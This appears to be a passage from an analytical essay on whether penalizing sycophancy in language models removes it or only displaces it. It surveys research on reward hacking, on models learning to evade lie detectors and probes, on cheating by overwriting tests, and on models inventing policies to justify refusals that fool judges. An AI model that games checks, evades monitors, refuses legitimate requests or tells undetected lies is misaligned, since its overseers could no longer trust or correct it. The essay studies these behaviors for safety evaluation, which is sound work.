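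The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that calculating the total net effect requires counts of crimes, not rates, for much the same reason. A developer can turn rates into counts by multiplying each rate by the number of conversations of that kind that users have. Even then, adding the counts assumes that every sycophantic answer is equally harmful. If agreeing with a false medical claim does three times as much damage as endorsing a bad plan, the 300 prevented answers outweigh the 600 added ones.

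### Choosing the buffer

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* sets three requirements for a buffer. Evaluators must have a specific reason to expect displacement there, its size must be proportionate to the treated area, and no other intervention should affect it. The guide applies these requirements to new targets, methods and times as well as to places. If a city gates its alleys to stop burglars from using back doors, for instance, evaluators should check for break-ins at the front.

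In a city, displaced crime may not move to the nearest streets. Ratcliffe and Breen point out that a river or a gang boundary may stop offenders from moving next door, while a similar housing project farther away may attract them. In Camden they drew the buffer partly by asking officers how far a displaced offender would travel. For a model, a reasonable place to start is behavior that pleases users, that the model already shows fairly often, and that the detector doesn't flag. The developer should also search the penalized training data for buffer prompts, because if the penalty reached some of them, B would be part of A.

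Displacement can go undetected if the buffer, the surrounding area where researchers look for it, is large. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green looked for displacement around hot spots in Minneapolis where the police had doubled or tripled their patrols. At one hot spot, the number of crime calls changed by 49 from one year to the next, a statistically significant change. The surrounding two blocks produced 1,116 calls a year, so even if all 49 had moved there, calls would have risen by only about 4%. Weisburd and Green conclude that studies designed to detect a direct effect are biased toward finding no displacement. They add that if some crime moved into the buffer but the patrols also prevented an equal amount there, the buffer would look unaffected. Measuring a model's average sycophancy on all topics other than the penalized one has both problems. If the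 penalty made answers about plans more sycophantic and answers about law less so, the average might not change.

The developer needs to choose the buffer before seeing any results. Someone who tests 20 topics and then picks the worst one as the buffer will nearly always find displacement, and picking the best will nearly always show diffusion. The Minneapolis data show how easily choosing areas by their results can pick up changes that the intervention did not cause. Weisburd and Green limited their analysis to the 13 of 55 treated hot spots where calls had fallen significantly. Calls had also fallen significantly in seven control hot spots, which did not get the extra patrols.

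### Scoring the answers

Testing the model with the same judge that supplied the penalty will overstate how much sycophancy has fallen. Training rewards any answer the judge accepts, including sycophantic answers it fails to detect, so answers that have only changed form will count as corrected.

An experiment on mathematics shows how large this error can be. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model solve school math problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those judgments. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same data and training method, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate. The problem therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

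Switching to a different judge helps, but not reliably. In Zhou's experiment, judges from two other model families also became more likely to accept the wrong answers. Even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the scores of small judges and tested them with a larger one. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the training score kept rising while the larger judge's score began to fall, so the separate test exposed the problem. When the small judges reasoned first, the larger judge's score rose too, but partly because the models had learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that forbade it and then declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled both the larger judge and another model used in a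 public benchmark.

Neither experiment concerned sycophancy, but both suggest that a test should depend as little as possible on a judge's impression of the answer. For factual claims, a developer can compare the model's final answer with a known solution. When a test needs a judge, the order in which the judge works can affect how many wrong answers it accepts. Zhou's judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when asked to check a given solution, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A sycophancy judge could likewise decide whether the user is right before it reads the response.

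Judges also disagree about what counts as sycophancy, especially when a model hedges. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), one judge called 6.67% of a set of responses sycophantic, and another called 35.30% of the same set sycophantic. They seemed to differ over whether a response that neither endorses nor refutes a false premise is acceptable. If a penalty causes tactical displacement by turning open agreement into evasive hedging, sycophancy will appear to be gone under the lenient judge, but much of it will appear to remain under the strict one. Reporting both results would at least make the disagreement visible.

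A judge that makes random mistakes distorts the WDQ less. Suppose it flags a fraction *t* of sycophantic answers and a fraction *f* of all others. A true change of *d* in the sycophancy rate is then measured as (*t* − *f*) · *d*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both models and both sets of prompts, *t* − *f* cancels out of the WDQ, although the net gain will look too small. Training against the judge breaks this condition. In Zhou's experiment, the gap between the rates at which the judge accepted correct and wrong answers, which corresponds to *t* − *f*, shrank from 0.31 to 0.06.

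Checking a sample by hand gives an estimate of these error rates. In *SyPS* (2026), a GPT-4-based judge agreed with manual labels on 86.4% of open-ended responses, excluding unclear cases. For a displacement test, the sample should include answers from both models and both sets of prompts, with error rates calculated separately for each, because an overall average could hide a judge that fails only on the penalized model.

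Even a perfect judge may not measure what the developer intends. Yao and colleagues argue that the rate at which a model changes its answers reflects both how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training changes the firmness much more. A penalized model might therefore change fewer answers because it has become more confident in general. Recording each model's confidence before the user objects would help to distinguish this from a weaker response to the user's claim.

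### Prompts that the old model failed

Developers often build tests from reported failures, which makes almost any new model look better. Suppose an old model and a new one each have a 30% chance of giving a sycophantic answer to any prompt. The developer runs the old model on 1,000 prompts and keeps the 300 or so that drew a sycophantic answer. The old model's recorded rate on those prompts is 100%, while the new model's is about 30%, so sycophancy seems to have fallen by 70% when nothing has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time.

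*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that anyone can build a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model makes some errors. Absolute scores on such a test therefore don't measure the model's ability. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that tests built around one model's failures lowered that model's score disproportionately. One of their selection methods also favored examples that human annotators disagreed about, so comparisons between models depended on the most contentious labels.

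This error exaggerates the penalty's success in the treated area and can hide displacement in the buffer, where an apparent improvement offsets a real rise in sycophancy. Comparing the penalized model with a control model mostly corrects for the error, provided neither model was used to choose the prompts. Both then produce fresh answers to the same prompts, so any advantage this gives them over the old model applies to both.

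### How many prompts and how many models

A small test can easily miss displacement. A developer needs about 770 buffer prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 26% in the worked example, at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 prompts per model, the test would miss the rise about 70% of the time. If the rise were only from 20% to 22%, the developer would need about 6,500 prompts per model for the same 80% chance.

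The comparison requires fewer prompts when both models answer the same ones, because some prompts are hard for both models and this shared difficulty cancels out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for this paired comparison and a correction for prompts that come in groups. Ten rewordings of one business plan carry less information than ten different plans, and treating the rewordings as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

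Even with 1,000 prompts per set, the worked example leaves much uncertainty. The 95% margin of error on the rise of 60 is about ±37, so the WDQ could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to −0.32. The break-even point for the buffer's traffic could therefore be anywhere from three to 13 times A's traffic. At ten times A's traffic, the best estimate is that users are worse off, but the test can't quite rule out that they are better off.

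These calculations cover only the choice of prompts. Training also involves chance, because the random seed determines details like the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the same recipe gave one model a harmfulness score anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project to make a model reason in Greek. The researchers trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and accuracy varied more between those runs than it had with any change to the data or the method. This overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

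The standard deviation between those runs was about 4.4 percentage points. If sycophancy varied as much, two identically trained models would typically differ by about six points, which is the size of the rise in the worked example. Using more prompts would only measure the same two models more precisely, so the developer would have to train several control models and several penalized ones. That is expensive, which is why most results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for instance, come from a single model. Some traits vary less. In the Greek project, the model reasoned in the same language across all three seeds, so developers need to find out how stable sycophancy is before deciding how many models to train.

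Testing several buffers, however, raises the risk of a false alarm. If a penalty has no effect on ten independent buffers, the chance that at least one shows a significant change at the 5% level is 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can apply Holm's correction to every comparison, including those that a developer might prefer not to report. With ten buffers, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its threshold. To detect the rise from 20% to 26% at the strictest threshold, a developer would need about 1,300 prompts per model in that buffer, up from 770 without the correction.

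### Telling the outcomes apart

The quotient can't detect overcorrection, in which a model disagrees, hedges or withholds praise when agreement or praise is warranted. A penalized model that contradicts everyone would never give a sycophantic answer, so the rates in the worked example would fall from 400 to 0 in A and from 200 to 0 in B. The WDQ would be 0.5, which looks like a diffusion of benefits. To rule out overcorrection, both sets need matching prompts in which the user is right or the work deserves praise.

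The table shows how the penalized model differs from the control model under each outcome. More than one outcome can occur at once, for example when a penalty displaces sycophancy to one topic and causes overcorrection on another.

| Outcome | Sycophancy in A | Sycophancy in B | WDQ | Errors where agreement is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Falls | Rises | Below 0 | No change |
| Residue | Falls | No change | About 0 | No change |
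| Diffusion of benefits | Falls | Falls | Above 0 | No change |
| Overcorrection | Falls | May fall too | Often above 0 | Rise in A, B or both |

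## Why a penalty can remove a behavior or only redirect it

A penalty on detected sycophancy lowers the reward for the answers it catches, and training then shifts the model toward answers that get more reward. If honest corrections now get the most, sycophancy falls. If some undetected form of flattery gets more than honesty does, that form becomes more common, and the penalty has displaced the behavior.

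### Four conditions for displacement

A penalty can displace sycophancy only if four conditions hold:

1. Pleasing the user still earns reward when the detector doesn't flag the answer.
2. Some way of pleasing the user escapes the detector.
3. Training can find it, which usually means that the model already gives such answers occasionally.
4. It gains more than it costs. The costs include any reward lost for accuracy or quality, and the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

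Similar conditions apply to reward hacking in general, where a model earns high reward without doing what its developers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that any reward compresses complex human values into a simple score, so some bad answers score as well as good ones. Training then pushes the model toward those bad answers when they are easier to produce.

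An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Before training, a model responds to a false claim with open agreement 20% of the time, subtle agreement 5% of the time, and a correction 75% of the time. Both kinds of agreement earn 1 point more than a correction, but the detector catches only open agreement, which loses 3 points. With β = 2, the earlier formula for the ideal solution gives weights of 0.20 × *e*⁻⁴ ≈ 0.004 for open agreement, 0.05 × *e*² ≈ 0.37 for subtle agreement, and 0.75 for correction. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the third row of the table.

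| | Open agreement | Subtle agreement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Trained without the penalty | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.3% | 33% | 67% |
| With the penalty, but agreement earns no extra reward | 0.1% | 6% | 94% |
| With the penalty, but the detector also catches subtle agreement | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99% |
| With the penalty, but the model starts with only 0.01% subtle agreement | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99% |
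| With the penalty, but subtle agreement loses 1.5 points for quality | 0.5% | 2% | 97% |

Even when all four conditions hold, the penalty helps by reducing total agreement from 71% to 33%. But subtle agreement more than doubles, from 14% to 33%, which gives a WDQ of −0.33.

Each of the last four rows removes one condition, and subtle agreement never exceeds 6%. But if agreement earns no extra reward, subtle agreement stays near its original 5% because nothing reduces it. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive has the same limitation, but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced.

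The formula treats training as a perfect search, but real training can only reinforce answers that the model actually writes. In experiments reported in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a model typically wrote 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. A kind of answer that the model initially gave once in a million tries would have only a 10% chance of appearing during such a run, if nothing made it more likely along the way. Training can still reach a rare answer through a series of small changes, provided that each one increases the reward.

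The reward a model can get from honest work, compared with cheating, also matters. Wong and colleagues gave a model programming problems that it could solve honestly or by overwriting the tests that checked its code. Without any penalty, it learned to cheat in all ten training runs on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones. Honest attempts succeed more often on easier problems, so the model gains less by cheating.

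### Lies and lie detectors

The closest controlled test of these conditions concerns lying. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) models a developer with two groups of raters. The cheap raters can't recognize lies and tend to prefer them to the truth, while the expensive raters recognize lies and reject them. To save money, the developer sends an answer to the expensive raters only when a lie detector flags it. The setup deliberately preserves the incentive to lie by rewarding undetected lies more than the truth.

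Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with some background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an internal log records that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it.

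The detector was a probe that read a language model's activations at the end of each answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the dataset and could make it stricter or more lenient by moving its threshold. The strictest setting caught 99.8% of lies but also flagged a quarter of truthful answers. They assigned a reward of 2 to an uncaught lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a caught lie, and drew preference labels at random with probabilities based on these rewards. An uncaught lie beat the truth about 73% of the time. The paper gives a caught lie a 5% chance of beating the truth, but its formula and rewards give 12%.

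They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these labels with two methods. DPO trains on the existing pairs. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. A reward model fitted to the labels supplied the scores. Neither method used the detector directly, so the model could learn the detector's weaknesses only through the labels.

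| Training | Lies caught by the detector | Lies among the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No detector | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. In an appendix, the transition for the same reward model is nearer 60%, so the exact threshold is uncertain. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector weakened but stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. GPT-4o classified which answers were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

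These results compare models trained with stronger and weaker detectors, without an unpenalized control. Since the raters in this setup prefer uncaught lies, a model trained with no detector would probably lie often too. The increase from 22% to 93% may therefore have occurred because the weak detector prevented very little lying, not because it caused more.

### Why the threshold is so high

A simple calculation suggests that a much weaker detector should have been enough. If the detector catches each lie with probability *p*, the expected reward for lying is

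2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*.

Lying yields more reward only if this exceeds 1, the reward for telling the truth, and that requires *p* to be below one third. Calculating from the preference labels instead of the rewards gives a similar threshold of about 38%. The observed threshold was roughly twice as high.

The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught, but a real detector almost always catches some kinds of lies and often misses others. Reinforcement learning makes the missed kinds more common. A detector that catches 57% of the lies in a dataset can therefore catch very few of the lies the trained model tells. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, models trained with GRPO almost always evaded the detector used in their training.

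A 95% detection rate does not remove the incentive to lie, because an uncaught lie still earns a reward of 2 and the truth a reward of 1. But it leaves the reward model fewer uncaught lies to learn from. About 2,900 of the 58,500 preference-training examples would contain one with the 95% detector, compared with about 25,000 with the 57% detector, so the reward model had trouble learning which lies would succeed. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the reward model's ability to recognize uncaught lies changed much less than the rate of lying did.

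When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisier preference labels, the threshold rose from about 60% to about 75%. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore need a better detector as well. Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of size across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, although they expect larger models to learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples.

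Wong and colleagues tested more directly whether systematic errors are the problem. In their programming tasks, they simulated imperfect detectors by reversing a random share of the true labels, so the detectors had no consistent weakness for the model to learn. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these simulated detectors reduced cheating as well as or better than real probes and AI judges of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% detector, the expected reward was 0.8 points for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so the simple calculation correctly predicted that honest attempts would prevail.

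Accuracy measured before training poorly predicts how well a detector will work as a penalty. Wong and colleagues' judges performed similarly on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training and allowed less cheating. The judges also shared some weaknesses. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34%.

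### Limiting the search

The KL term can keep a model from learning to tell lies that a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave varied the term's coefficient, which corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formula. A larger coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, roughly 90% of the model's answers were undetected lies when the coefficient was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as the coefficient increased. With a detector that caught about 91%, the coefficient made much less difference.

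This protection depends on a reasonably honest starting model. In Cundy and Gleave's study, 78% of the original model's answers were truthful, and the additional fine-tuning before GRPO did not make it lie often. Developers often apply a sycophancy penalty to a model that is already sycophantic, as OLMo 3 was in tests after fine-tuning. A strong KL term would then limit displacement but also preserve much of the sycophancy the developer wants to remove.

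DPO limits the search differently, because the model learns from existing answers and does not try out new ones. Changing the KL coefficient hardly affected how often the model lied. As the detector weakened, the rate of lying roughly followed the share of labels that favored lies, which suggests that the model learned how often raters preferred lies but not which lies would escape detection. DPO's only advantage here is that it is worse at finding what a detector misses, and it can still spread a trait present throughout its training pairs, as it did with OLMo 3.

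False alarms are another problem. In the main experiment, expensive raters reviewed every flagged answer, so truthful ones kept their reward. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version in which every flagged answer received −1, even if it was true. Most of the resulting models were honest when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies. Above 90%, lying increased again, possibly because the wrongly penalized answers gave the reward model more information about how the detector worked. The result is preliminary, and one model accounted for much of the increase. But an automatic penalty on sycophancy has the same design unless someone checks the flagged answers.

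The main limitation is that Cundy and Gleave studied lies about given background information, not sycophancy. Such lies can be identified by checking the answer against that information, whereas judging sycophancy may require deciding whether a business plan deserves praise or whether an omitted concern was important. Sycophancy also has more intermediate forms, such as faint criticism or a vague answer, which may make it easier for a model to find variants that go undetected. On the other hand, real raters don't reward every undetected form of flattery, unlike the raters in this experiment, who rewarded undetected lies. The 70 to 75% threshold is therefore not a safe target for a sycophancy detector.

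### Probe penalties on sycophancy

An early attempt to penalize sycophancy with a probe came from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe on about 400 examples to give each response a sycophancy score *S*, using the activations of the reward model that was judging the response. The new reward was

*R̂* = *R* − λ*S*,

where *R* is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward from one response to another.

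To test the new reward, they asked a model to comment on 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem in some prompts, claimed to dislike it in others, and gave no opinion in the rest. For each stated opinion, GPT-4 judged how often the comments were more positive than those written when the user gave no opinion. The positivity gap is the rate for liking minus the rate for disliking. For one model, Starling-LM, the rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points.

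Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes *N* responses and the one with the highest reward is kept. As *N* rose to 32, the positivity gap widened under the original reward from UltraRM, a reward model, but narrowed under the penalized reward. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and narrowed further with it.

This reduced one kind of sycophancy, but displacement was unlikely to show up in this test. Best-of-*N* sampling does not change the model, and picking one of 32 responses can make any given response at most 32 times as likely. Something the model writes once in 10,000 tries can therefore appear in at most 0.32% of the selected answers, whereas reinforcement learning can make it much more frequent. The probe worked on political questions outside its training data, but Papadatos and Freedman tested whether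 the selected responses were less sycophantic only on poems. The positivity gap would also shrink if the model praised every poem equally, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the feedback became more accurate.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a model for withdrawing or correcting its false statements. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but that figure includes the benefit of choosing the best of 32 samples.

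Wong and colleagues tested a probe penalty on sycophancy by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer patients' medical questions. Each question ended with the patient's suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. This scoring imitates a reward that favors accuracy but is biased toward agreement.

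The original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. On a separate test, the probe flagged only 18% of the sycophantic answers and 10% of the others. With a penalty of 1 point, endorsing a wrong diagnosis would still earn 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 points on average, while some other wrong answer would earn −0.10. The penalty may therefore have failed because it was applied too rarely. In that case, the remaining sycophancy would be residue rather than displacement, because the model would not have learned to evade anything.

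Wong and colleagues then made three changes. They lowered the probe's threshold so that it caught 75% of sycophantic answers, replaced some difficult questions with easier ones, and dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. Sycophancy fell 22.4 percentage points below its level in the unpenalized model. This matched the level in a model trained without the half point for agreement, and medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. With similar changes, an AI judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without lowering accuracy.

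The lower threshold also made the probe flag 48% of the non-sycophantic answers. Penalizing them all would have discouraged many good answers, but dropping them mainly leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from. The measured outcome was whether the answer endorsed the wrong diagnosis, so agreement in subtler wording would still have counted. That measure did not cover other habits, such as validating patients' worries and using more flattering language, which the model also developed in the unpenalized runs although the reward did not directly favor either. The drop in endorsements of the wrong diagnosis therefore does not show whether the improved methods reduced those habits too.

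### When the detector loses track of the behavior

A penalty can also make a probe less accurate without changing the behavior it was meant to detect. Training may alter the model's activations so that the same kind of answer gets a lower score. In Wong and colleagues' programming tasks, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had always missed. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted, and the probe became worse at recognizing answers it would have caught before.

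Dropping flagged answers prevented this shift in activations, probably because the model received no direct signal about how to lower the probe's score. It did not stop the model from cheating in ways the probe had missed from the start. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more often, but with the largest, set in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs deteriorated until the model gave only incorrect answers.

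The probe's design may affect whether a model learns to evade it, but the evidence is mixed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade simple linear probes but not probes that use attention or focus on the highest-scoring part of an answer. Wong and colleagues used a probe of this more robust type, but their model still evaded it.

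How the probe's score is used in training also matters. Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on number puzzles in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary GRPO raised the rate of cheating from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The setting favored this penalty because the puzzles contained a legitimate pattern that revealed the answer, so an honest solution could earn as much reward as cheating. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated worked in only one of three attempts, so Wong and colleagues' success with dropping answers may not carry over to other tasks.

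Fel and colleagues tested two methods. One used the score only as a reward, and the other also let training adjust the activations directly to lower it. Both stopped the cheating. With the reward alone, the original probe's accuracy was still 87 to 90%, but with direct adjustment it fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A new probe fitted to the trained model reached 97 to 98% with either method, so the information was still there, but after direct adjustment the original probe could no longer detect it reliably. Text-based detectors can fail in a similar way. Researchers have found that penalizing a model's visible reasoning can hide its intent to misbehave without removing it.

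A developer can check for this by fitting a new probe after training. When Fel and colleagues penalized OLMo 3's reliance on its sycophancy direction, the original probe's chance of scoring a sycophantic answer above a non-sycophantic one fell from 98.1% to 93.1%. A newly fitted probe still separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers perfectly, which the penalty was designed to allow. Fel and colleagues measured sycophantic behavior only by whether the model abandoned its answers to exam questions when a user objected, so a model could pass their test and still overpraise a user's business plan.

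## Movement to other topics and kinds of conversation

Suppose a developer penalizes sycophancy in relationship advice and later finds the model flattering people about their spiritual insights. This is spatial displacement only if a control model, trained without the penalty, flatters them less. The same test applies to other changes of setting, such as a new language or a stored user profile, and to temporal displacement, in which sycophancy moves to later in the conversation.

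Sycophancy already varies a good deal with topic and wording. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions and found that users' opinions had more influence on questions about biography, the arts and sports than on other topics. When the user attributed a wrong answer to an expert, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" should answer, it fell by 29 points, to 28%. A penalty trained only on prompts that begin "I think" could leave much of this sycophancy in place.

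Training can raise sycophancy where nobody intended it. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which models trained to be warm and empathic became more sycophantic. The increase was not displacement, because the training did not penalize flattery, but it makes a similar side effect from penalizing sycophancy plausible enough to look for.

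### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a case in which the company trained against sycophancy on one topic and then tested others. The study began with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, of which about 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users. A classifier then picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a quarrel. Three quarters of these concerned health, careers, relationships or personal finance.

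An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

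Anthropic decided to work on relationships because that topic produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the sample and 25% of them were sycophantic, so they accounted for about a third of all the sycophancy found. Spirituality had a higher rate but produced fewer sycophantic conversations, so it must have made up less than about 8% of the sample. Across all topics other than relationships, the average rate was about 7%.

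Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic partly attributed the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice to these two facts. But if pushback adds nine percentage points in every domain, six more points of pushback would raise the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations by only about half a point, and the gap between relationships and the other domains was about 18 points. Either pushback increases sycophancy much more in conversations about relationships, or most of the gap has another cause, such as Claude hearing only one side of the story.

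To build the training data, Anthropic collected the patterns of pushback that had drawn sycophantic responses, such as users criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying large amounts of one-sided detail. Anthropic wrote these patterns into synthetic relationship scenarios and had Claude produce two responses to each. A separate instance of Claude then graded how well the responses followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Grading against a broad description of good conduct, rather than a list of flattering phrases, may have helped the training affect other topics.

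Anthropic used the new data in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, then evaluated both with what it calls a stress test. The test used real guidance conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and which users had shared through the feedback button. Anthropic gave each new model part of a conversation as though that model had written the earlier replies. This makes an honest answer harder, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation.

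Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance. Sycophancy also fell across all personal guidance, and Mythos Preview showed the same pattern. In one conversation, a user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Another user sought praise for their writing, then asked the model to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview said it had too little information to judge.

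### What the stress test could miss

These results look like a diffusion of benefits, since Anthropic trained on relationships and other topics improved too. Anthropic warns against reading too much into them, because many things change between generations of Claude and, without a counterfactual, it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new data. Measuring that would have required a control model, a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios.

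The choice of test conversations is a bigger problem for detecting displacement. Earlier models had failed in all of them, so regression to the mean may account for part of the improvement. The test also left out every conversation that the earlier models had handled well, which is where new failures would appear. Suppose the old model was sycophantic in 9 out of 100 conversations. The new model halves the rate in those nine, which removes 4.5 failures, but becomes sycophantic in 5% of the other 91, which adds about 4.5. The stress test would show a 50% improvement even though the overall rate of sycophancy had barely changed.

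An overall average can also hide differences between topics. Relationships made up a third of the sycophantic conversations in the original sample. If they made up the same share of the test conversations, halving sycophancy on that topic could lower the overall rate by about a sixth with no change elsewhere. Anthropic does not report a separate result for spirituality after training, although that domain started with the highest rate. A more informative test would replay a random sample of conversations, including those that went well, with both the new model and a control model, and report each domain separately.

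Even an actual rise elsewhere would be hard to interpret without a control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model was less sycophantic toward users than its predecessors. It also reports that the model was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) steered it to. For example, the model would write that the moon landing was faked after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false but the request seemed harmless.

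The results don't show that agreement moved from users to developers. Anthropic reports no control model here either, and nothing else in the results links the two changes. Following an instruction to write a conspiracy theory is also different from telling a user that the theory is right because the user believes it.

### User profiles and memory

Many assistants now add a profile of the user, or excerpts from earlier conversations, to the prompt before they answer. Tests that use bare questions don't cover this setting. To measure the effect of the added material, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to induce a model to agree with a particular invented person. They gave 14 models the same messages preceded by different material, and measured inappropriate agreement with their validity-aware grader. The long conversations in the table were about 32,000 tokens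 long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes).

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
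| A long technical conversation without a profile | −1.45 |
| A profile of someone else | Little change |

The matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, perhaps because the model gave the earlier text less weight. Personal conversations raised the rate even when they came from a different person, which suggests that a social setting has its own effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a study by Jain and colleagues (2026) in which both memory profiles and earlier interaction increased sycophancy.

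A user's attitude affected the models' agreement more than a profile did. With no added material, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% of the time with users who seemed very open to it. A developer who trains mostly on polite, open-minded users would leave out the users models are most likely to flatter.

The experiment shows that profiles make sycophancy more likely and that tests without profiles will understate it. It is not evidence that any developer's penalty displaced sycophancy into conversations with profiles, because it compared each model with itself, with and without a profile, and did not compare a penalized model with an unpenalized one.

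A larger profile effect in a penalized model wouldn't be enough to establish that sycophancy had been displaced into conversations with profiles. Suppose a control model agrees inappropriately 30% of the time without a profile and 37% with one, while a penalized model does so 10% and 20% of the time. The profile effect is larger in the penalized model, at 10 points instead of 7, but displacement would require its rate with a profile to be above 37%. The penalty reduced sycophancy in conversations with profiles too, though by less than in those without.

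These figures also don't measure how often real users encounter the problem. The people were invented, the messages were meant to provoke agreement, and each profile was directly relevant to the message that followed. A real assistant's memory may be sparse or out of date.

### Later in the conversation

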